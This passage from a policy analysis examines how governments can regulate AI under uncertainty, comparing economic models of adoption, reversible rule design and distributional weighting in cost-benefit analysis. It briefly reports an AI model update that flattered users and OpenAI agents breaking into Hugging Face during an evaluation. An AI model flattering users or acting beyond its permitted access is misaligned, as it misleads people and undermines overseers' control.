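Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree with Rinehart that governments are bad at predicting technology. They give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but think governments should use the time to build the ability to regulate well later.

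The case for building oversight institutions early assumes that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows much about what such systems will do or how best to govern them. It also assumes that a technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

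They want developers to report safety information to the government and publish the less sensitive parts. They also want governments to protect whistleblowers, pay for independent evaluations of models and hire more experts. They recommend better security at AI companies because theft removes options. For example, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability can delay its model's release, but this achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen the weights.

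This plan does better than Rinehart's on two of the conditions for option value, because it would produce information and leave officials better able to act on it. The main disagreement is over whether the information will arrive by itself. Winter and Bullock have the stronger argument for problems inside frontier developers.

They are less convincing about the burden on companies, which they call negligible. They describe the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule as roughly five companies each sending an email every few months. The department estimates that compliance would take each company 333 hours a year, which is a small burden for a frontier developer but more time than sending those emails would take.

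They also argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital, because even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost many times over. This doesn't follow, since the benefit might be small and the money has other uses. In the two-period example, information is worth at most 60 to a government that has to wait and at most 40 to one that could deploy permanently today. A government that spent more than this on evidence would be overpaying, even if the technology were very important.

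Another objection is that officials tend to use the powers they have. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, concedes that a libertarian may see the plan as giving the government new powers and promising that it won't invent reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could also use them against its opponents, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. Reporting duties and better testing carry much less of this risk, but they must eventually lead to a decision. Like Rinehart, Winter and Bullock say little about what finding should trigger one.

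Laws that prevent regulation can also be hard to undo. In 2025, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse such a ban or to pass a substantial federal law in its place. Someone who accepts Rinehart's argument for flexibility has a reason to oppose a ban like this, because it would have taken away the states' option to regulate.

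### Designing rules that are easier to undo

Analysts can often improve a rule by considering a more reversible version of it. *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* (Dudley, Pérez and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of storm surge barriers. Raising a barrier in steps, as new information arrived, could bring larger net benefits than fixing its height at the start, partly because the community could delay some of the spending. This approach works only if people can learn about the real conditions before the damage begins and their institutions can act promptly.

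A trial is the most direct way to get information. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models a company that can pay a small sum to try an AI system, then deploy it only if that looks profitable. The company can also wait for free, but it then learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A government could similarly require outside testing for one type of AI model for a year before extending the rule to others. It would learn more if it chose a comparison group in advance and had someone who didn't write the rule judge the results. It also has to be willing to drop the rule if the trial goes badly.

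Sunset clauses and review dates both prompt a legislature to reconsider a rule, but if it does nothing, the rule ends under a sunset clause and continues after a review date. Suppose the evidence after five years has a 60% chance of supporting the rule, and the legislature acts on the evidence, whether for or against the rule, only a quarter of the time. A sunset clause then loses a good rule 45% of the time, while a review date keeps a bad one 30% of the time. If losing a good rule costs £10 million a year and keeping a bad one costs £20 million, the expected annual cost is £4.5 million with a sunset clause and £6 million with a review date. The sunset clause is better here even though it leads to the wrong result more often.

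A sunset clause can also weaken a rule while it is in force. Pindyck notes that companies would probably delay some spending if they thought a policy might be reversed. A developer might hire a contractor to run its safety tests for two years instead of building a permanent team. That makes the rule cheaper to abandon but may make the tests worse.

With a trigger, the legislature now passes a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing in an independent test that it can carry out a serious cyberattack. This helps with the weakness in Rinehart's argument, because the response no longer depends on a slow legislature passing a new law. But the trigger has to come early enough for the regulator to put the rule into practice before models cause serious harm. If that takes the regulator 18 months and models start causing serious harm 12 months after the trigger,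 the rule arrives six months late. Developers may also learn to keep their models just below the trigger, so the regulator should be able to change the test.

The same goes for definitions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have updated the threshold much faster than the legislature. But if a regulator can change the threshold, start-ups can't be sure the rule will never apply to them. Winter and Bullock think the fixed threshold was probably meant to reassure them.

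None of these tools can reverse everything a policy does. If Britain introduced a copyright exception for AI training with a five-year sunset clause, Parliament could let the exception lapse, but models trained during those five years would still exist. Under the High Court's current view, those models would not be infringing copies. An assessment should therefore treat even a temporary exception as permanent for the works that developers used while it lasted.

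## Whether waiting or deploying teaches more

In the two-period example, the government learned whether an AI system was harmful by waiting, even if nobody used the system. That is realistic for some harms. A laboratory can check whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks before any customer has access to it. But nobody can find out how AI tutors affect a generation of pupils unless some pupils use them, so a government that bans the tutors while it waits for evidence will learn very little.

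Three economic models give different advice on how fast to adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: evidence arrives with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, in which case a disaster arrives at an unknown date and damages every sector using the new technology. Some of these sectors can then switch back, but others cannot. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

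A sector should switch when the annual gain is larger than the expected loss:

N − O > p × λ × η × [O ÷ (r − g) + (D − N) ÷ (r − G)]

N and O are the sector's annual output with the new and old technologies, and these outputs grow at rates G and g. D is the annual damage after a disaster, and r is the discount rate. The chance that the new technology is harmful is p, the annual chance of a disaster if it is harmful is λ, and the chance that the sector can't switch back is η.

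In their illustration, p starts at 20%, λ is 5%, η is 50% and r is 4%. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 30 years without a disaster, p has fallen to about 5%. A sector that would produce 100 a year with the old technology can then produce 120 with the new one, a gain of 20. If a disaster would cause damage worth twice the sector's new output, the expected loss is 18 a year, so the sector should switch. If the damage would be three times that output, the expected loss is 29, and the sector should wait.

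This is why the best path is gradual. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and the others follow as p falls. Putting the same numbers into the formula gives the share of the economy that should be using the technology each year, if no disaster has happened:

| Growth of the new technology | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 3% | 29% | 78% | 100% |
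| 3.8% a year | 5% | 14% | 30% | 58% |

After the first couple of decades, the technology that grows faster should spread more slowly. At 3.8% growth, the sector that gained 20 in year 30 would gain 72, but its expected loss would rise from 18 to 120, because in the model a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A stuck sector suffers this damage forever, and discounting at 4% barely shrinks damage that grows by 3.8% a year. A short delay also gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come.

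The result is less general than it sounds. If the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption. They also keep the discount rate at 4% however fast the economy grows. Under the British formula, with its multiplier of 1.25, an extra 1.2 points of consumption growth would raise the discount rate by 1.5 points. Damage in the distant future would then shrink faster, not slower, in present value. (The same multiplier would also make losses count for more if the disaster left people poorer, so the overall effect is unclear.)

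Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that evidence arrives at the same speed no matter how few people use the technology. They defend it by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early adoption might produce more evidence or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to later research.

Without regulation, companies in the model adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might adopt early when it should adopt late. A single tax on AI use would slow adoption everywhere without correcting the order. A government could correct the order by setting a different tax for each sector, if it knew enough about the damage, or by barring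 the most dangerous sectors from using AI until the technology had a longer safety record.

### Gans: evidence comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that the chance of discovering that an AI technology is harmful equals the share of the economy using it. If everyone uses the technology, they learn within one period whether it is harmful, but if nobody uses it, they learn nothing.

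Suppose the technology brings a benefit b each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage d. The chance that it is harmful is p. If the government can withdraw it after the first period, and we ignore discounting, then:

value of full use now = (b − p × d) + (1 − p) × b

As in the two-period example, the technology brings a benefit of 100 a period and, if harmful, damage of 400, for a net loss of 300. Without learning, deployment was worthwhile only if the probability of harm, p, was below 25%. If using the technology in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, that limit rises to 40%. At 30%, the technology loses 20 on average in the first period but gains 70 on average in the second, because the government keeps it only if it is safe. Here, learning is a reason to adopt faster, even if the government expects more harm than good at first.

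The answer changes if adoption is permanent, or if a laboratory can discover the truth during the first period without anyone using the technology. Here is the share of the economy that should adopt in the first period, with the same payoffs:

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, permanent | Learning by study, reversible | Learning by study, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
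| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Waiting for research results is a reason to delay only when adoption is hard to undo. If the government can withdraw the technology and expects it to do more good than harm, people may as well use it while research continues. When adoption is permanent and use is the only way to learn about the technology's effects, a partial rollout can be best, because wider use reveals more but leaves more people with any harm it causes.

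Gans thinks study works well for products like drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a laboratory as in the world. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how millions of people behave. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of the paper, applies this to the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their largest models. A pause that produces no new knowledge is justified only if the government is very worried about the harms.

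The case for speed depends heavily on how much a small trial reveals. In the reversible case with a 30% chance of harm, full use is worth 50. Under the model's assumption, a trial in 10% of the economy catches only 10% of harmful technologies. That leaves too much risk to continue, so the trial loses 2. If the same trial caught 90% of them, it would be worth 59, more than full use. In a 2024 article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That is good advice if small trials reveal a lot, but under the assumption in the reversible version of the model, full use does better.

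The case for full use is also weaker when harms are slow to appear. If full use revealed the harm in the first period only half the time, the value of full use would fall from 50 to 5. Damage to pupils' learning could easily go unnoticed until after a government has made its decision.

### Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles: developers and regulators disagree

Both of those models describe what a well-informed government should want. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines how to get a developer to do what the government wants when the developer honestly believes the technology is safer than the government thinks it is.

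The usual economic answer is to make the developer pay for the harm, which works if the developer and the government agree on how likely the harm is. Suppose instead that they disagree about an AI product. It is worth £100 million to its users, who pay the developer that full amount, and it might do £1 billion of damage to everyone else. The government puts the chance of this at 15%, so it expects £150 million of damage and opposes the release. The developer puts the chance at 5%, so it expects to pay £50 million in compensation and releases the product.

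Even then, it would fail if the developer couldn't pay for all the damage. A company with only £300 million to lose and a 15% chance of causing damage would expect to pay £45 million, and would go ahead.

The government could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate. A £150 million tax would stop this release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax can produce the right final decision but struggles to produce the right amount of testing beforehand. In their model, a developer can release the product to a limited number of users to learn about its effects:

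chance of learning = (users in the test ÷ users needed for certainty)^a

Here a is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that a small test is more likely to give an answer. If a test needs a million users to be certain of giving an answer and a is 0.5, a test with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of giving one. If a is 0.05, the chance is about 79%.

An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable launch, so it wants to include more users than the government would. When *a* is 0.5, a developer who thinks the information is worth twice as much, relative to the cost of the test, chooses a test four times as large. The government could correct this by taxing optimists more heavily, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists. A single tax rate makes some tests too large and others too small.

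The solution in the model is a rule with two stages. The government approves full release immediately if:

value to each user − expected harm to that user ≥ expected harm that each extra user causes to everyone else

Otherwise, the government limits how many people can use the product during a test, then uses the results to approve full release or order a withdrawal. Every developer in the model would choose a test at least as large as the limit, so the government doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

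Financial regulators already let companies try products on a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced these "sandboxes" in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. The EU's AI Act requires at least one sandbox in each member state and sets rules for trials on real people, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025). But entry to the EU sandboxes is voluntary, and the AI developers most confident about their products may see little reason to join.

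The argument is weakest in measuring success by the government's beliefs. If the developer in the example is right about the 5% chance, the product has an expected net benefit of £50 million, and stopping it is a mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) goes further. It compares policies for two competing technologies and finds that liability and other rules applied after the harm outperform advance restrictions in many cases.

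If release is permanent, the two stages in Guerreiro and colleagues' model become a single decision to approve or forbid. In practice, a test is often easier to undo than a full release. A developer can let 1,000 people use an AI model on its own servers and then end their access, even if it plans to publish the weights later.

### Which model fits a given rule

| Model | What people learn | How they learn it | What they can undo | What policy follows |
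|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster is coming | Time passes without one | Adoption in some sectors | Adopt gradually, with the most dangerous sectors last |
| Gans | Whether AI does more harm than good | Use or study, in separate versions | Everything or nothing, in separate versions | Speed up if use teaches and withdrawal works; consider delay if adoption is permanent |
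| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | How much harm AI does to users and others | A test with a limited number of users | The early release | Approve or test, then decide on full release |

To choose between them, an analyst needs answers to these questions:

- **Would the harm appear without real users?** Testers can look for hacking ability in a laboratory, but not for most effects on jobs or elections.
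- **How many users would it take, and how long?** If a harm affects one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people has only about a 10% chance of producing even one case.
- **Can anyone withdraw the product, and would the harm then stop?** Hosted models usually allow this, but published weights don't.
- **Do the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, and could the developer pay for the damage?** If the answer to both is yes, liability may be enough.
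- **Does the damage grow with the technology's abilities?** If it does, faster progress may be a reason for more caution.

Software that ranks job applicants fits Gans's reversible case fairly well, because an employer can stop using it and its decisions leave records. A trial with a few employers would probably reveal more than another year of debate. Publishing a frontier model's weights is close to the permanent case, so study should come first. When a developer hosts a frontier model itself, testers can check the model's hacking ability before release, but its effect on employment will appear only afterwards. A rule that relied only on testing or only on monitoring would miss one of these problems.

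An analyst may not know how much people will learn from use and how much from waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both, and recommend that the regulator limit how quickly a developer can scale up and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. The developer in their model is keener on the technology than society is, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, it probably has a good reason, such as bad news that the regulator hasn't seen. The limit therefore works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned. It also gives other people time to prepare defences. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), adds that a sandbox's limits should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change, so the regulator would not raise a limit just because a company had reached it.

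### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Recent experience supports parts of all three models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model under the name Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this as the kind of limited release in their model, which is meant to reveal risks before wider deployment. The release is good evidence that such tests are practical, but weaker evidence that a law should require them, because Anthropic restricted access without a law requiring it.

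Small trials can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version, although some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The trial had enough users, but it measured whether they were pleased, which is a poor way to detect flattery. Wider use exposed the problem, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, much as in Gans's reversible case.

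Some misuse appears only after release because it needs a real attacker. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, and later attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The company could see the activity and close the accounts because the model ran on its own service. If the attackers had downloaded the model, Anthropic would probably have learned nothing from their use. A government that wants to learn from deployment therefore has to make sure that someone monitors how the model is used.

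Tests can also do harm, and none of the three models accounts for this when the evidence comes from study. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking part in an evaluation. An assessment of a testing rule should count the risk of accidents during the tests and the cost of containing them.

Liability has become harder to rely on. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from the policies they sell to companies. Without insurance, a large developer may become more careful because it would have to pay for any damage itself, but a small one could go bankrupt and leave its victims with little compensation.

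These cases are too few, and too dependent on what companies chose to publish, to show how often testing succeeds. A regulator could measure this by requiring developers to record which problems were found before release and which were found after. If testers found 80 problems and users later found another 20, testing would have caught 80% of the problems known so far. The regulator should calculate this figure separately for each type of harm, since tests may catch most security flaws but miss almost all effects on behaviour.

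### What the models leave out

All three models describe a single country, but Britain can wait while Americans use a new AI system and learn from their experience at little cost. This makes waiting more attractive for a small country than it is in Gans's model, particularly if the harm stays where people use the system. But if every country waits for the others, nobody learns anything. Waiting also gives less protection against harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks, because Britain could suffer them without having adopted the system. Guerreiro and colleagues say such harms require international cooperation, which their model doesn't cover. A country might also refuse to slow down because it fears a rival will get ahead, even if both would prefer to go slower.

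The models also treat AI as one technology whose safety people gradually discover. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance that the technology is harmful from 20% to about 8%. If developers replace their AI systems every few months, a good record for the old systems is weaker evidence about the new ones. An analyst who assumes that confidence grows over time should explain why evidence from old systems applies to new ones.

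Finally, some harms are too large to learn from because they would kill everyone or destroy the institutions that could respond. Gans's argument for faster adoption doesn't work for these harms, so the evidence has to come from study or from smaller failures with similar causes.

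## Counting who gains and who loses

Cost-benefit analysis normally gives every pound the same weight, whoever gains or loses it. A rule can therefore easily pass a cost-benefit test while making thousands of people poorer. Analysts can respond by giving more weight to poorer people's gains and losses, or by working out how to compensate those who lose out, but economists disagree sharply about both.

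### The compensation test

Economists usually justify adding up everyone's gains and losses in pounds with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, but they don't have to do so. Donald Kenkel, an economist at Cornell, treats this test as the basis of standard cost-benefit analysis. He thinks analysts should measure efficiency and describe who gains and loses, then leave judgements about fairness to decision-makers.

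Suppose a copyright exception brings AI companies and their customers £100 million and costs creative workers £60 million. The winners could pay the workers £60 million and still have £40 million left, so the exception passes a cost-benefit test even if the workers receive nothing.

This is harder to accept when the loss is certain and the gain is speculative. If the £100 million is really a 10% chance of £1 billion and a 90% chance of nothing, the exception still passes on average. But nine times out of ten, the workers lose £60 million and there are no winners to compensate them. If compensation came only from actual gains, the winners would have to pay £600 million of the £1 billion for the workers to break even on average, and the workers would still usually get nothing.

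People who lose from one AI rule may not gain from another, because the gains from many of these rules depend on how valuable AI turns out to be. If its value is modest, most of the rules adopted in the hope of large gains from AI will fail together, and the same illustrators and translators may lose from several of them. The usual defence, that each person's losses and gains even out across the many rules governments make, is stronger when the rules' results are independent. With 20 independent rules, each with a 10% chance of a large gain, there is only a 12% chance that none produces one.

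Incumbents can also overstate how certain their losses are. Under any British copyright law, British creators would still face much of the harm they fear, because developers can train their models abroad. An analyst who multiplies the gains by their probability should do the same for the losses.

### How distributional weights work

A distributional weight makes a pound count for more when it goes to a poorer person:

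weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

The reference is usually the national median income, so a pound to someone on the median counts as one pound. The exponent η (eta) is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when someone's income rises by 1%. The multiplier in the British discount rate is the same quantity, but there it is used to compare people today with their richer descendants, rather than rich and poor people today.

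With η at 1.3, a pound to someone on twice the median counts as 41p, and a pound to someone on half the median counts as £2.46. If everyone who gains the £100 million is in the first group and everyone who loses the £60 million is in the second, the result depends on η like this:

| η | Gain counts as | Loss counts as | Net result | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 million | £60 million | +£40 million | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis |
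| 0.25 | £84 million | £71 million | +£13 million | Implied by US income tax rates |
| 0.37 | £77 million | £78 million | About zero | Switching value |
| 1 | £50 million | £120 million | −£70 million | A pound's value halves when income doubles |
| 1.3 | £41 million | £148 million | −£107 million | British guidance |
| 1.4 | £38 million | £158 million | −£120 million | US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn |

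The exception fails once η is above about 0.37. An assessment can report that figure, so a minister who cares only slightly about inequality can see that the rule still passes.

Weights also change how an analyst treats transfers, which normally cancel out. If a developer's shareholder with twice the median income pays £1,000 to a novelist with half the median income, the weighted total rises by about £2,060. A licence fee could therefore pass a weighted test even if it led to no new books.

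The formula works best for small changes. Suppose someone on a median income of £30,000 loses half of it. The weight at the starting income is 1, so the formula values the loss at £15,000. But each pound matters more as the person gets poorer, and adjusting the weight as income falls, with η at 1.3, raises the figure to about £23,000. The standard weights therefore understate the harm from a rule that puts people out of work, even if η is right.

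### Sector is a poor guide to income

It would be easy to treat creative workers as the poor side and the AI industry as the rich side, as the example did. But film studios have wealthy shareholders, and a cleaner may use a free chatbot to write job applications. Here are the same £100 million and £60 million with a more mixed set of winners and losers:

| Household income | Weight (η = 1.3) | Gains | Losses |
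|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the median | 0.41 | £40 million | £40 million |
| Median | 1 | £40 million | None |
| Half the median | 2.46 | £20 million | £20 million |
| Total before weighting | | £100 million | £60 million |
| Total after weighting | | £105 million | £65 million |

The net gain is £40 million with or without weights. The earlier loss of £107 million came entirely from assuming that everyone in a sector has the same income.

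Kenkel recommends filling in such a table by first working out who ultimately bears each cost and then finding out how much those people earn. A developer that pays a £100 million levy might recover £60 million by charging its subscribers more, leaving its shareholders (some of them abroad) and staff to bear the rest. The analyst would then need data on subscribers' incomes. A £10 increase in the annual price is 0.05% of a £20,000 income but only 0.01% of a £100,000 income, so if both groups subscribe at the same rate, the increase takes a larger share of the poorer group's income.

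Household income is also a flawed basis for the weights, because an illustrator who earns £12,000 and lives with a well-paid lawyer would receive a low weight even if the rule wiped out all the illustrator's earnings.

### What the British and American guidance says

HM Treasury sets η at 1.3, based on a review of international evidence. Its analysts adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children before applying the weights, because the same income goes further for one person than for a family of four. If a proposal aims to redistribute money, or has very large effects on who gains and loses, officials should estimate the effect on each group's welfare. If the distributional effects are small, a short description is enough.

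Officials who use weights must show the unweighted result alongside the weighted one. They may also test different incomes for each group, which can change the weighted result a great deal. If the losers in the first example had incomes at 60% of the median instead of 50%, their £60 million loss would count as £117 million, not £148 million.

American agencies briefly had a similar option. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 let them use weights with an η of 1.4 and make the weighted figure their main result, as long as they also published the unweighted one. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, this guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024, less than a year before the Trump administration withdrew it.

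### The argument over weights

OMB had asked nine experts to review its draft. One of them, Blomquist (2025), summarises their advice in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (OIRA is the part of OMB that reviews regulations). Blomquist reports that eight wanted the ordinary, unweighted figure to remain the main result. The ninth, Christina Romer, did not address that point directly, but wanted agencies to publish the costs and benefits for each income group before applying any weights.

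Not everyone rejected weighting. Kenneth Gillingham strongly recommended allowing it alongside the standard analysis, and Cary Coglianese accepted it as an occasional supplement. The British practice of showing both weighted and unweighted figures is close to what these two wanted.

Kip Viscusi, an economist known for research on the value of a statistical life, would have removed the section on weights. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, argues that the weights reflected OMB's own view of fairness and that society had never agreed to them. He expected any Republican or centrist Democratic administration to drop them. That would also create a practical problem, because agencies can't compare assessments over time if the method changes with each president.

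Viscusi also points out that American agencies already favour poorer people when they value lives. Richer people will pay more to reduce a risk of death, but agencies use the same average value for everyone. For a worker at the 10th percentile of income, that average is about 1.9 times what the worker's own choices would imply. If the average is $10 million, the worker's own figure is about $5.3 million. Applying a distributional weight to the $10 million would adjust for the same inequality twice. The main benefit of an AI safety rule may be lives saved, and analysts who weight the costs of such a rule should still use the standard value of a life without weighting it.

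Kenkel makes a more basic objection, that studies can show an extra dollar means less to a person as they get richer, but not how much it means to one person compared with another. So η is partly a moral choice. He calculates that the American weights would have been 0.186 for the richest fifth and 10.739 for the poorest. With those weights, a policy that took $1,000 from the richest fifth and delivered $20 to the poorest would pass, because the loss counts as $186 and the gain as $215.

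The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that works on inequality, supported the weights. In a comment letter, Equitable Growth (2023) replied that ordinary analysis also involves a choice, because it treats an extra $100 as worth as much to Bill Gates as to a poor person. According to the letter, much of the research puts η between 1.2 and 1.8.

An η of exactly zero is hard to defend. Kenkel himself cites research suggesting that American income tax rates are consistent with a low η of about 0.25. The copyright exception in the first example passes at 0.25 but fails by a wide margin at 1.2. No study can settle which value is right, so an assessment should report the unweighted and weighted figures side by side, along with the switching value.

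### Redistributing through taxes instead

Many economists would rather adopt every rule whose total gains exceed its total losses and use taxes and benefits to help poorer people. A tax system can reach all poor households, while an AI rule affects only those who work in certain jobs or buy certain products. Blocking a useful rule is also an expensive way to help someone if a cash payment would help them as much.

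This argument suggests a limit on the weights. Kenkel quotes a textbook estimate that it costs American taxpayers between $1.50 and $2 to deliver $1 through a transfer programme, partly because taxes discourage work. If a government can give a poor person $1 at that cost, it shouldn't accept a rule that costs others $5 to provide the same benefit. The textbook therefore concludes that a poor person's dollar should count for no more than 1.5 to 2 times a rich person's, compared with about 6 times in the first British example.

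The same estimate weakens the compensation test. If delivering £1 costs £1.50, the winners from the copyright exception would have to pay £90 million to make up a £60 million loss, and would still come out ahead. At £2, they would have to pay £120 million, more than they gained. The exception passes only if delivering £1 costs less than £1.67. An analyst who relies on later redistribution to make a rule fair should include the cost of redistributing.

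The redistribution might not happen, either. A department can introduce a copyright rule this year, but it can't commit a future chancellor to higher benefits. Taxes also depend mostly on how much people earn, not on why their earnings fell. A translator whose income drops from £45,000 to £30,000 would pay less tax but might not qualify for any benefits.

### What people lose when they lose a job

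British appraisals normally assume that displaced workers find other work, so the national total largely leaves out job losses, but the workers can still lose income for years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms were still earning about 25% less several years later. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost an average of 1.4 years of earnings over the rest of their careers, in present value, if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone earning £30,000, that would be a loss of £42,000 or £84,000.

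Long-serving employees probably have more to lose than most workers, because some of their skills are useful only to their old employer. Neither study covers freelancers, who make up much of the creative workforce and can lose commissions without being dismissed.

AI can also reduce employment without any layoffs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% of a human wage, human employment fell by 12.2 workers, 7.2 through layoffs and 5.0 through reduced hiring. When AI cost as much as a person, there were no layoffs, but unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points, entirely through reduced hiring. The simulation is too simple to use as a forecast, but it shows how a scheme that compensates only laid-off workers could miss many of the people who lose out.

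### Taxing or slowing the technology

If compensating people displaced by a technology is difficult, a government might tax the technology instead. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) examines when this makes sense. If the government could tailor payments to each person, it should leave robots untaxed and compensate the losers directly. But income tax treats two people on £30,000 alike, even if robots have cut one person's wages and raised the other's. A robot tax can help by changing what people earn before tax, though it also makes production less efficient.

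Their method needs only an estimate of how robots affect wages at each level of income. It compares a robot tax with changes to income tax that leave people at each level equally well off, so the answer does not depend on how much the government dislikes inequality. Using American evidence on industrial robots, they get a tax of 3.78% to 6.42%. The figure varies between versions of the research, and *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT news article (Dizikes, 2022), gives 1% to 3.7%. Either way the tax is small, and it may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages.

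These numbers should not be copied into an AI rule, because the evidence comes from factory robots between 1990 and 2007, which mainly hurt lower-paid workers. If AI mainly reduces the pay of lawyers and programmers, it could narrow the gap between rich and poor, and this argument for a tax would no longer hold.

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that a government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer switch to other kinds of work, are still in the labour force. Once those workers retire, the best tax is zero, because younger people can choose their careers with robots in mind.

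Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that the government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers take time to find new jobs and often can't borrow to cover the gap, so they value money today much more than companies do. Suppose automation costs a worker £10,000 now but brings the worker £12,000 in five years. At a 3% interest rate, the £12,000 is worth about £10,400 today, so the change looks worthwhile. But if the worker can borrow only at 20%, the £12,000 is worth about £4,800 today, less than half the cost. Companies use the lower rate when they decide how fast to automate, so they automate too quickly.

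In their model of the American economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over ten years and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the time needed to complete half of the automation from 16 years to 22. The effects on welfare, measured as a change in consumption, are modest:

| Group | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated jobs | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
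| New generations | −0.08% |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

So slowing automation also creates losers, including people who have not started work yet. Beraja and Zorzi consider supplementing displaced workers' wages instead. Matching the benefit of the tax would cost about $20,000 for the average affected worker, and the total would far exceed the budget of the existing American programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade.

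The model is fitted to changes in American wages since 1980. Faster automation by AI would give workers less time to adjust, which strengthens the case for slowing it, but each year of delay could also cost more if AI brings larger gains. The tax applies only to investment that replaces workers. A rule that slowed all AI development would hold back medical tools as well as software that replaces clerks, and this model gives no reason to do that.

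### Paying the losers

Weighting can stop a rule that hurts poor people, but if the rule goes ahead anyway, the weights pay them nothing. A government that wants the rule and its benefits has to find another way to help, and the main options reach different people:

| Method | Who gets help | Effect on automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on each automated job | Whoever the government chooses | Slows it | Also stops some useful automation |
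| Tax on profits | Whoever the government chooses | Little or none | Raises little if AI makes no profit |
| Licence fee | Owners of works used in training | Can increase it | Misses people who lose work but own little useful data |
| Retraining | Workers who can change occupation | Little direct effect | Mixed results, and workers need an income while they study |
| Wage supplement | Displaced workers in lower-paid jobs | Little direct effect | Expensive, and misses people whom nobody hired |

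*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why the first two methods differ. A company that saves £30,000 a year by automating a job keeps £24,000 after a 20% profit tax, so it still automates. A levy of £35,000 a year on each automated job would stop it. The paper treats the profit tax's lack of effect as a failure, because in its model companies automate too much. For a government that only wants money to compensate people, it is an advantage, since the tax raises revenue without blocking efficient automation. (In practice, this requires a tax that lets companies deduct the full cost of their investment.)

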